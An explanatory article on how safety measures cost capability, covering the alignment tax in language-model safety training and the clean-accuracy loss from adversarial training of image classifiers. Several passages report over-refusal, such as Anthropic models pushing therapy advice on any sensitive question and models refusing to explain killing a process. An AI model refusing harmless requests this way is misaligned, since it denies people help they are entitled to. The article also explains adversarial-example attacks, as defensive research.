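# Safety interventions with demonstrated capability costs in machine learning

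## What it means for safety to cost capability

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that extra safety training raised the score of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on a test of refusing harmful requests from 56.6 to 99.9 out of 100. The same training cut its score on a test of following precise instructions from 67.3 to 43.3.

Capability means how well a system does useful work, such as answering questions, writing code or recognising what a photograph shows. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A safety measure is any step a developer takes to make the system less likely to cause harm, such as changing its training, removing some of its knowledge, or placing a filter between it and its users. The measure's capability cost is how much worse the system does at useful tasks than it would without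 the measure. Alignment tax is a broader term that covers any lost capability, extra computing power or delay that comes from making an AI system safe or aligned, where aligned means that the system acts as the people responsible for it intend.

People speak loosely of safety costing capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes a range from no tax to a tax so heavy that no performance survives, and adds the possibility that safety makes a system more capable. A reader replied that "alignment tax" could refer to three different quantities: how much harder it is to build the safe advanced AI closest to present technology than the closest dangerous one; how much harder advanced AI is likely to be to build if it has to be safe than if it can be either safe or dangerous; and how much safety work reduces the usefulness of AI systems on average.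 Benchmark scores are evidence only about the third, and safety work could improve today's systems on average even if safe advanced AI remained far harder to build than dangerous advanced AI.

Some authors treat "safety tax" as a synonym, but it also has a narrower sense, which goes back to *Safety Tax* (2025). In that sense, it means the reasoning ability that a language model trained to reason step by step loses through safety tuning. The trade-off is older than either phrase. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trace it to image classifiers trained on deliberately altered pictures.

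### Putting a number on the tax

A language model learns in two stages. During pretraining, it gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller, chosen set of examples to make it an assistant that answers questions. Safety training is usually fine-tuning that includes examples of the model refusing requests. Because fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters (the model's internal numbers) that store what it learned in pretraining, it can unintentionally damage other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the capability loss from safety training to this interference, which they describe geometrically.

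They define the tax on a chosen benchmark by subtraction:

tax = score before the safety step − score after it

If a model scores 80 before safety training and 74 afterwards, its tax is 80 − 74 = 6 points, or 7.5% of its original score. If it had scored 83 afterwards, the tax would have been −3 points, a gain. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which counts any gain as a tax of zero. The choice of formula affects averages over several tests. If a model loses 6 points on one test and gains 3 on another, subtraction gives an average tax of 1.5 points, while setting the gain to zero gives 3.

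The score in this formula often comes from one of two benchmarks, MMLU or MT-Bench. MMLU measures general knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 school and professional subjects, so blind guessing earns about 25%. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness in conversation with 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and a strong language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Neither test can replace the other. For example, a model can keep its MMLU score while its written answers get worse, because MMLU requires only the choice of a letter.

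### Four kinds of cost

Llama's lower score on the instruction-following test is a loss on tasks unrelated to safety. A model can refuse to help build a bomb and still obey a word limit, so the aim of the training did not require this loss. Better methods should be able to avoid such losses, at least in principle.

Losses on neighbouring legitimate tasks are harder to eliminate. Knowledge of how a virus spreads is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers, so a developer who removes it from a model takes it from both. Broad benchmarks are poor at detecting these losses. If a model's score drops 30 points on virology and stays the same on every other subject, its average over MMLU's 57 subjects falls by about half a point, which most readers would dismiss as noise.

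Compute and delay are a third cost, and developers can sometimes lose less capability by accepting more of it. In a comparison by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, plain safety fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes. Mixing in general training data, a common way to protect a model's other skills, took 4 hours 5 minutes and raised the text processed from 4.0 to 25.2 million tokens. On Llama it also weakened the safety training, and the refusal score was 71.4 instead of 97.3. Their own method took 2 hours 56 minutes. Studies that report only benchmark scores leave this cost out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis of the race towards artificial general intelligence, treats the alignment tax mainly as computation and time that slow a developer down. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the work of fitting a new technique into existing training, on the grounds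 that developers adopt simple safety techniques more readily.

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a different kind of cost because the model may not have lost any ability. For example, a model may be able to explain how to kill a frozen computer process but refuse because the request contains the word "kill". Exam-style tests such as MMLU rarely detect over-refusal because few of their questions look dangerous.

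### The claim that safety comes nearly free

The best-known evidence that safety measures barely reduce capability comes from two studies at Anthropic, an AI company, published in December 2021 and April 2022. In the first, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested seven language models of the same design, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Their main safety measure was a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They compared each model's scores with and without the prompt placed before each task, and also tried fine-tuning the models to behave as if it were there.

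The prompt markedly lowered the smaller models' scores on two tests of writing short Python programs, but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, though changes in the formatting of the questions affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax is small for large models, but added that more intensive interventions might well reduce capability.

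*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) studied such an intervention, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in models of the same seven sizes. Paid workers conversed with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some brought everyday tasks and picked the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful one. The main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. A separate preference model learned from these choices to predict which reply people would favour, and the language model was then trained to produce replies that the preference model rated highly.

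Bai and colleagues ran the resulting models on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion, including MMLU. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse on a wide range of tests, a decline the researchers called severe. The two largest models improved on every test except the trivia set TriviaQA when the prompt had no worked examples, and did as well as before when it had them. Programming results differed by model size in the same way. The researchers presented these findings under a heading that included the phrase "Essentially No Cost to Performance", and answered the question of whether alignment training compromises capability with "an almost-categorical no".

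There are reasons to doubt the dividing line at 10 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues pointed out that nearly all their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training examples suited the largest models best. Their format for multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Other 2022 results did not fit the line either. InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that included some larger than Anthropic's, lost performance on some public benchmarks after RLHF, until OpenAI mixed more pretraining into the process. As evidence for how the tax varies with size, Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, lists the two Anthropic studies and one on forgetting, none of which found that it grows. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found that safety scores levelled off at around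 4 billion parameters, and that the post-training method had the most influence on a model's balance between safety and usefulness.

The more important limit is the kind of safety these studies tested. The prompt that Askell and colleagues used contained no example of an assistant resisting a harmful request. Bai and colleagues did train for refusal, but they measured average behaviour and wrote that they had not addressed the worst case, in which somebody searches for an input that makes the model fail. They also did not try to remove dangerous knowledge. Their result is good evidence that a large model in 2022 could learn to be a polite and fairly cautious assistant without scoring worse on standard tests, but it doesn't show how much capability a model would lose in being made to withstand a determined attacker.

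Even this mild form of safety led to unhelpful refusals. Earlier in the project, many of the models answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much training for harmlessness relative to helpfulness, and partly fixed it by raising the share of helpfulness prompts. Workers who judged helpfulness alone still preferred models trained only for helpfulness over models trained for both, and the researchers expected caution to "cut into model performance on the margin".

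### Why the same measure can look cheap or expensive

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, links reported capability losses to particular training and testing methods, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The measured loss depends most on the experimenter's choice of baseline model, test tasks, and strength of the safety measure.

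In Bai and colleagues' programming results, whether RLHF reduced capability depends on the baseline. Their largest code model solved more problems after RLHF than before, which makes the alignment tax negative. But the model without RLHF did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. RLHF teaches a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, so a comparison with a raw pretrained model can hide the losses from caution behind the gains from instruction-following. A comparison with a model trained only to be helpful shows those losses.

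Sun, Zhang and colleagues began much nearer to that stricter baseline. Their formula refers to a pretrained model, but their experiments started from the "Instruct" version of Llama, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant. That model had little left to gain from learning to follow instructions, so any loss of capability was easy to detect. Compared with the raw pretrained model, the same final system might well have shown a gain in capability.

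The choice of tasks makes as large a difference. These are the scores of that one Llama model before safety training, after it, and after a further step that blended the safety-trained parameters with the original ones:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After safety training | After blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Turning down harmful requests | 56.59 | 99.87 | 83.29 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 67.28 | 43.25 | 62.11 |
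| MMLU | General knowledge | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.21 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 22.90 | 26.94 | 24.92 |

The full safety training lowers the Llama model's score by 24 points on IFEval and 2 points on MMLU, and raises its GPQA score by 4. Somebody who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the training had barely reduced capability, and MMLU is often used to check that a safety measure has done no harm. In experiments on correcting unsafe behaviour, Canale accepts a correction only if MMLU accuracy stays within two points of its starting value. An earlier stage of the Llama training would have passed that check, with a loss of 1.1 points on MMLU, although its IFEval score had already dropped by 10. Averages can mislead in the same way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also compute an overall gain that pools safety and capability benchmarks. By that measure the fully trained model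 improves by 19.7%, despite losing more than a third of its IFEval score. They advise readers to go by the separate results.

The last column of the table shows the effect of the intervention's strength alone. Blending keeps 27 of the 43 points gained on StrongReject and shrinks the loss on IFEval from 24 points to 5, so most of the capability loss came with the last 16 points of safety gain. With the same training method, a developer could truthfully report a small capability loss by accepting the lower refusal score, or a large one by insisting on near-perfect refusal. The Pareto frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where any further gain in safety means some loss of capability. A single pair of before-and-after scores gives at most one point near this frontier and reveals little about its shape.

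One remedy is to fix the safety level first. Canale defines capability cost as the capability a model loses in reaching a stated safety target, such as a harmful-answer rate below some threshold, and proposes expressing the loss either in benchmark points or as an equivalent amount of training compute. Two safety methods can then be compared at the same safety level. Existing studies rarely allow this because, Canale found, they define the safety level in different ways.

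## The accuracy image classifiers lose to adversarial training

Researchers test almost every defence for image classifiers against the same attack at the same strength, so they mostly avoid the problem that Canale found in studies of language models. Their results provide an unusually uniform record of how much capability one safety measure removes.

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns by adjusting its parameters, also called weights, until its outputs match the labels on its training pictures. Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000. The measure of capability is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures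 that a classifier labels correctly.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Researchers have known since 2013 that accurate image classifiers are easy to fool this way, often with changes a person would not notice. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would push the classifier towards a wrong answer, then changes all the pixels at once. Each change is tiny, but the effects add up across the thousands of values in a picture.

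To compare defences, researchers limit how far the attacker may alter the picture. Each pixel in a colour picture is stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Under a bound of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. ImageNet studies usually allow 4/255. Papers call these ℓ∞ attacks, after the mathematical name for the largest change to any single number. In an ℓ2 attack, the limit is on the overall size of the alteration, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ2 bound for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 would give an alteration of size 1.74, so the ℓ2 bound allows a much smaller overall change.

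Attacks sometimes change what a picture shows, although the bound is meant to prevent this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, collected the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled their best classifier. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. By the team's criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the original object, so people also make some of the errors that count against a robust classifier.

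### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence. The developer attacks the training pictures while training is under way, and teaches the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. In mathematical form, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and δ the alteration. The classifier's output for the altered picture is f(x + δ; θ), and the loss L grows as that output gets worse. The inner part of the formula describes the attacker, who looks for the permitted alteration that raises the loss the most. The outer part describes the developer, who looks for the weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average. Ordinary training has the same outer part, but δ is always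 zero.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a small random alteration to the picture. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It moves every value by a fixed amount in that direction, then brings any value that has passed the bound back to it.

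Suppose the random start has moved a red value from 100 to 103 and the step size is 2, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' settings. If a higher value increases the loss, the attack moves it to 105, then 107, then 109, which it reduces to the limit of 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the value starts to fall. After ten steps, the developer updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked picture. The next batch of pictures needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed.

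Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per iteration as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, which run a picture through the network to get an answer. The backward pass that works out how to change the weights takes about twice as much compute, so an ordinary iteration takes 3 units. Each attack step takes 2 units, one for a forward pass and one for a smaller backward pass that works out changes to the pixels but not the weights. Ten steps take 20 units, and one extra pass on the original picture brings the attack to 21. The weight update then takes 6 units instead of 3, because the team used the TRADES loss, which scores the clean and attacked versions of each picture together, and this brings the total to 27. Training on the attacked pictures alone would take 23 units, nearly eight times the ordinary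 amount.

Robust classifiers also benefit from far more training pictures than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The team's best model trained on 500 million examples drawn from 300 million different synthetic pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A developer generally has to repeat adversarial training for each new task, according to *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a theoretical paper on whether one robust pretraining run could serve many tasks.

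Adversarial training takes less compute when each training attack uses one step instead of ten, but this can ruin the defence without any sign of it in the clean accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares several one-step methods on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation bound of 12/255, the simplest method produced classifiers with 80.2% clean accuracy that the test attack fooled on every image. The paper's own method kept 32.1% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

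### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a standard attack. It depends heavily on which attack is used. At a bound of 8/255, one classifier from the same 2025 experiments scored 51.3% against PGD with 50 steps and 42.4% against AutoAttack, a stronger test that has become the standard.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Three use the classifier's gradients, including two improved versions of PGD, and the fourth uses only its outputs. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so the designer of a defence cannot make it look strong by choosing a weak attack, by accident or on purpose.

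RobustBench is a public leaderboard that lists the clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy of published defences. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model tops its CIFAR-10 list for perturbations of up to 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The 2018 model from the paper that established adversarial training with PGD has 87.14% and 44.04%. The list also includes one classifier with only ordinary training, which reaches 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

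AutoAttack can still overstate a defence's robustness. *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks designed to beat a particular defence. MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already robust classifier, had 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered this to 73.10%, so it ranks second. Another defence's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Some entries near the bottom of the list have more than 90% clean accuracy but less than 2% robust accuracy.

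### How much clean accuracy is lost

The RobustBench leaderboard makes it easy to compare robust classifiers with each other but not with ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 robust models from the leaderboard in four settings, and subtracts the clean accuracy of several kinds of ordinary model from that of each robust one.

Some baselines come from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. Bunzel used the best ordinary model there, the median model, and the median of the top ten. Another set of baselines matched each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture, meaning the same design and size of network. These matched comparisons come closest to measuring capability cost, because they remove most of the difference between old and new, or small and large, networks. The averages are as follows, with losses in percentage points:

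| Setting | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against median ordinary model | Loss against same architecture (models compared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 (10) |
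| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 (30) |

The typical robust classifier loses about 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture. The loss is about 4 points when the attacker is weaker. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, losing 8 points triples the number of mislabeled pictures, from 4 in every 100 to 12.

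The last column covers only 90 models, because Bunzel could not find a published ordinary score for every architecture. For another 94, Bunzel substitutes the score of a related network. This hardly changes the average loss on CIFAR-10, which becomes 7.6 points at 8/255, but it raises the loss on CIFAR-100 from 14.0 to 17.5 points. The 17.5 looks like a mistake. Bunzel's numbers imply that the stand-in for the large WideResNet-70-16 network scores 95.34% on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75%. Bunzel reports exactly the same 95.34% for a smaller network, WideResNet-40-8, on the much easier CIFAR-10. Some captions are also unreliable. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy, although the average in the tables is 87%.

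Bunzel reports that only two robust models beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 attack and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 baseline is a stand-in, a WideResNet-40-8, and every robust model in that setting with an exact architecture match loses at least 0.84 points. The study also mentions a WideResNet-70-16 that scores 0.17 points above the same stand-in, but the stand-in is much smaller, and an ordinary network of the full size might well score higher. The ImageNet model does have an exact match, but its lead is small, and Bunzel preferred ordinary ImageNet models trained with the original recipes to ones trained with improved recipes, which tends to favour the robust models.

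The averages also mix very different models. On CIFAR-10, the largest loss against the best ordinary model is 54.8 points, for a five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy whose designers wanted to prove its robustness mathematically. The smallest loss among exact matches at 8/255 is 2.18 points, for a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy. That model lost little accuracy because it gained almost no robustness, with a robust accuracy of 1.35% on RobustBench.

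The best robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average. The strongest WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 3.8 points below Bunzel's baseline for this architecture (96.0%) and 2.6 points below RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (94.78%). On CIFAR-100, the leading robust model of the same architecture loses 6.9 points of clean accuracy, with 73.85% clean and 39.18% robust accuracy.

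Even these smaller losses may be underestimates, because the robust models trained on synthetic pictures that the ordinary models did not have, 20 million for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for CIFAR-100. The synthetic data may also distort the robustness scores. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether those scores rise partly because the synthetic pictures resemble the test pictures too closely.

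### Why the choice of baseline matters so much

The accuracy a model appears to lose depends on which ordinary classifier it is compared with. The leading ImageNet model in Bunzel's data, a Swin-L network with MeanSparse added, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary classifier and 3.8 points below that of the median one. The two gaps differ so much because the ImageNet entries on Papers with Code range from 38.1% to 91.0%.

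The best ordinary model is a demanding standard. For ImageNet it is CoCa, a very large Google model from 2022 trained on a huge collection of other pictures, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra data, but the best score was still 91.0%, so the filter evidently misses CoCa. A company can use the comparison with CoCa to see how much accuracy it would give up by choosing the most robust classifier over the most accurate one, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary one from its own publication year, but this changed little because the record scores date from 2022 or earlier.

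By that yearly comparison, the gap has narrowed. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2019 trailed the best ordinary classifier of the time by an average of 12.4 points, and those from 2024 trailed by 8.1. On ImageNet, the gap fell from 25.0 to 13.7 points.

Papers on new defences seldom show these gaps. Bunzel attributes this to habit and practical difficulty rather than bad faith. Robustness researchers write for each other and want to know whether a method beats earlier robust models. They also favour architectures that rarely top ordinary leaderboards, and because they use extra data, it is unclear what a fair ordinary baseline would be.

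*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to a ResNet-18 classifier and reports a clean accuracy of 84.37% on CIFAR-10, against 85.04% for a "vanilla" model that had already had adversarial training. The module lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 3 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%. Compared with Bunzel's figure of 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18, the loss in clean accuracy is 8.7 points.

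### The loss grows with the strength of the attacker

The safety target affects capability as much in classifiers as it does in language models. In the 2025 one-step experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with the paper's own method to withstand changes of up to 2/255 had 89.0% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell to 85.7% at 4/255, 79.8% at 8/255 and 71.1% at 12/255. Accuracy against AutoAttack also fell, from 76.1% at the smallest bound to 32.1% at the largest, because each classifier faced an attack as strong as the one it had trained on.

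Training for robustness to accidental damage, such as noise or blur, seems to reduce accuracy very little, if at all. The leading models on a separate RobustBench list for common image corruptions label about 93% of damaged CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and keep nearly 97% clean accuracy, more than the ordinary classifier on the main list. So the accuracy loss comes from defending against an opponent who searches for the classifier's weak points, not from robustness in general.

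*RobustART* (2021) tested a weaker form of adversarial training that mixes clean and attacked ImageNet pictures in equal numbers. Clean accuracy rose for transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, but fell for convolutional networks, the older design that scans a picture with small filters.

### Robust models since 2024

The robust models in Bunzel's study and the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard all date from 2024 or earlier. Later methods show little sign of having eliminated the accuracy loss.

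Gonçalves and colleagues' module is one of them. Another is the method in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which aims to reconcile clean and robust accuracy. It weakens the attack on training images that the classifier finds hard to tell apart, and adds a training term that rewards smooth changes in the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reaches 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for plain adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10 reaches 87.54% and 51.76%. The two networks' clean accuracies are 9.3 and 8.5 points below Bunzel's scores for the same architectures with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a PreActResNet-18 trained with a further refined version has 56.92% clean accuracy, 16 points below the ordinarily trained network.

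Neither team's classifiers come close to the top of the leaderboard, partly because the networks are small and partly because researchers who compare training methods usually agree not to use extra data. The classifiers improve on earlier robust models under those rules, but they recover less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

The best available scores for ImageNet have barely moved. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) chose four robust classifiers they considered state of the art for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November. Clean accuracy ranged from 71.0% for a ResNet-101 to 79.7% for a Swin-L, and robust accuracy from 42.2% to 62.3%. The Swin-L's clean accuracy is less than a percentage point higher than that of Bunzel's leading 2024 model, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size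 because the new scores come from a sample of only 1,000 pictures.

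## Why robust image classifiers are less accurate

Robust classifiers typically lose about 8 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and researchers disagree about why. If robustness and accuracy inherently conflict, no amount of data or computing power will eliminate the loss. If the loss comes from how developers train robust classifiers, better training should shrink it.

Developers often add altered copies of training pictures, such as mirror images, because the extra variety makes a classifier more accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training had a similar effect on small samples of data, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. But the benefit faded as they added training pictures, and eventually the robust classifiers became less accurate than ordinary ones.

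### One reliable feature and many weak ones

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification task simple enough for a proof. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

If p = 0.95, the feature x₁ matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The sign of any one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Their average is far more informative, because averaging 10,000 draws reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. When y = +1, the average centres on 0.03, three standard deviations above zero, so it has the wrong sign only about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that ignores x₁ and uses the sign of this average therefore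 has about 99.9% clean accuracy.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with each feature's natural variation. When y = +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature. Their average now centres on −0.03, and the accuracy of the classifier that relies on them falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The attacker cannot flip the sign of x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

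Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict in their task. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

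The factor of 19 comes from a count. In 100 typical examples, x₁ points to the right class in 95 and the wrong class in 5. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes only one mistake in the 100, so it must follow the weak features against x₁ in at least 4 of those 5. An attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class in all 100 examples. In 95 of them, x₁ still points to the right class, and these look the same to the classifier as the 5 unattacked examples in which x₁ was wrong. It therefore follows the weak features at least four times in five and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. It also gets the other 5 wrong, because every feature now points to the wrong class.

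More data would not help, because the limit follows from the task itself. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 with 10,000 of them), a standard linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on unlimited data has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

The team looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while the robust one ignored every pixel whose relation to the label was weaker than a threshold. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels back raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

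This is good evidence that ordinary classifiers get some of their accuracy from brittle features. It is weaker evidence that robust classifiers must give up that accuracy, because the only robust feature in the invented task is wrong 5% of the time, and photographs may contain better ones. People can recognise a horse in a slightly altered photograph, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They added that today's networks might depend on such features even if a perfect robust classifier exists.

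### Errors near the boundary

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is where one region meets another. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this boundary to split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

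Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted alteration can push across the decision boundary. The 2018 model that established PGD training has a robust error of 55.96% on RobustBench, which consists of 12.86% natural error and 43.10% boundary error.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which reducing one part of the error must increase the other. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has 50% error with or without an attack. However, moving a point into the next stripe changes its correct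 label, which attacks on images are not supposed to do.

Their training method, TRADES, turns the division into a loss with an adjustable balance:

loss = L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term compares the classifier's output for the clean picture x with the correct label y, and rewards clean accuracy. In the second, the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ whose output differs most from that of x. Reducing this difference pushes the boundary away from the training pictures. The developer chooses 1/λ, and a larger value gives more weight to robustness. The team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten settings, including these, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack:

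| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As robustness increases, further gains require larger losses of clean accuracy. Raising the parameter from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On the easier MNIST digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 adds 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

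The loss also depends on the training method. With a larger network, TRADES at 1/λ = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for plain adversarial training. Dividing the error into two kinds does not itself imply a conflict between them, because a classifier with no errors of either kind would also satisfy the equation.

Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on the data. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) proves, without assuming any particular data, that a classifier's clean and robust error rates add up to at least the share of inputs whose predicted class an attacker could change. Suppose that share is 30% for every highly accurate classifier on some task. Each of them must then have a robust error of at least 15%, since robust error is never smaller than clean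 error, and only a less accurate classifier could have a lower one. The proof leaves open whether photographs meet this condition, and Bahmani cautions against drawing general conclusions from simple invented data.

### Too little training data

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 and found that the robust network was less accurate only on new pictures. Both networks labelled every clean training picture correctly, and the robust network also labelled the attacked versions correctly. On clean test pictures, the robust network was 87.3% accurate and the ordinary one 95.2%. A network of this size can evidently represent a rule that is accurate and robust on the 50,000 training pictures, but adversarial training did not find one that was as accurate on new pictures as the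 ordinary network's.

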